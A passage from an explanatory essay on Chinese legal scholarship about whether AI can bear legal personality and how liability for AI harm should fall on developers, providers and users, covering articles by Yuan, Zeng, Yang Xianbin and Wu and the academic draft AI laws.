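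Yuan called for insurance in 2017, and Feng accepts it as one option. An insurer will want to know how often delivery robots hit cyclists, and that rate doesn't depend on whether the policy is in the robot's name or the firm's.

### Yuan's later articles and Chinese law

In 2023, Yuan published *生成式人工智能的责任能力研究*, an article in *Oriental Law* on the capacity of generative AI to bear responsibility. Its title indicates that he was still asking what the AI itself can be responsible for, but it doesn't show whether he still favoured limited personality.

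Zeng doesn't mention legal personality in the abstract of his 2024 article. He focuses instead on private technology capital, which he writes is becoming the real holder of power in digital space. His call for fuller duties on the parties responsible for AI is consistent with the piercing rule, which also places responsibility on the people and firms behind the machine. It is less clear whether he still wanted AI to have the separate personality that the rule would set aside. His description of generative AI as a "production tool" looks like a retreat from that idea. But the term is an economic one, and in the same sentence he says such AI has the capacity to act, which was his reason in 2017 for making AI a legal subject.

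Chinese law has not adopted Zeng's proposal. The Civil Code does not list AI as a subject. Its product rules make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, and the government's 2023 interim measures hold providers of generative AI services responsible as producers of the content. Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, assumes that generative AI is not a civil subject and proposes graded liability for providers. A provider that neglects its duty to check content would normally pay only a supplementary share, and could recover the money from others. A provider that knew or should have known of the infringement would be jointly liable, and might owe punitive damages.

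Academics have produced drafts of a general AI law. One group released a draft in March 2024, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). The expert draft *Model AI Law 2.0* appeared at about the same time. In *人工智能法:必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium on these drafts, the editors noted that even the aims and structure of such a law remained in dispute.

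The liability disputes are about which people and firms should pay, and on what basis. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024) divides the responsible parties into developers, providers and users, and argues that developers shouldn't be the first to be held liable. It recommends liability without fault (strict liability) for high-risk AI. For limited-risk systems the defendant would have to disprove fault, and for low-risk ones the victim would have to prove it. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, objects that the label "high-risk" can't by itself justify strict liability, and would keep fault as the general rule. Wu also rejects making AI a legal subject. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, reports that by June 2026 China had stepped up its research on AI legislation and was going to move ahead with drafting.
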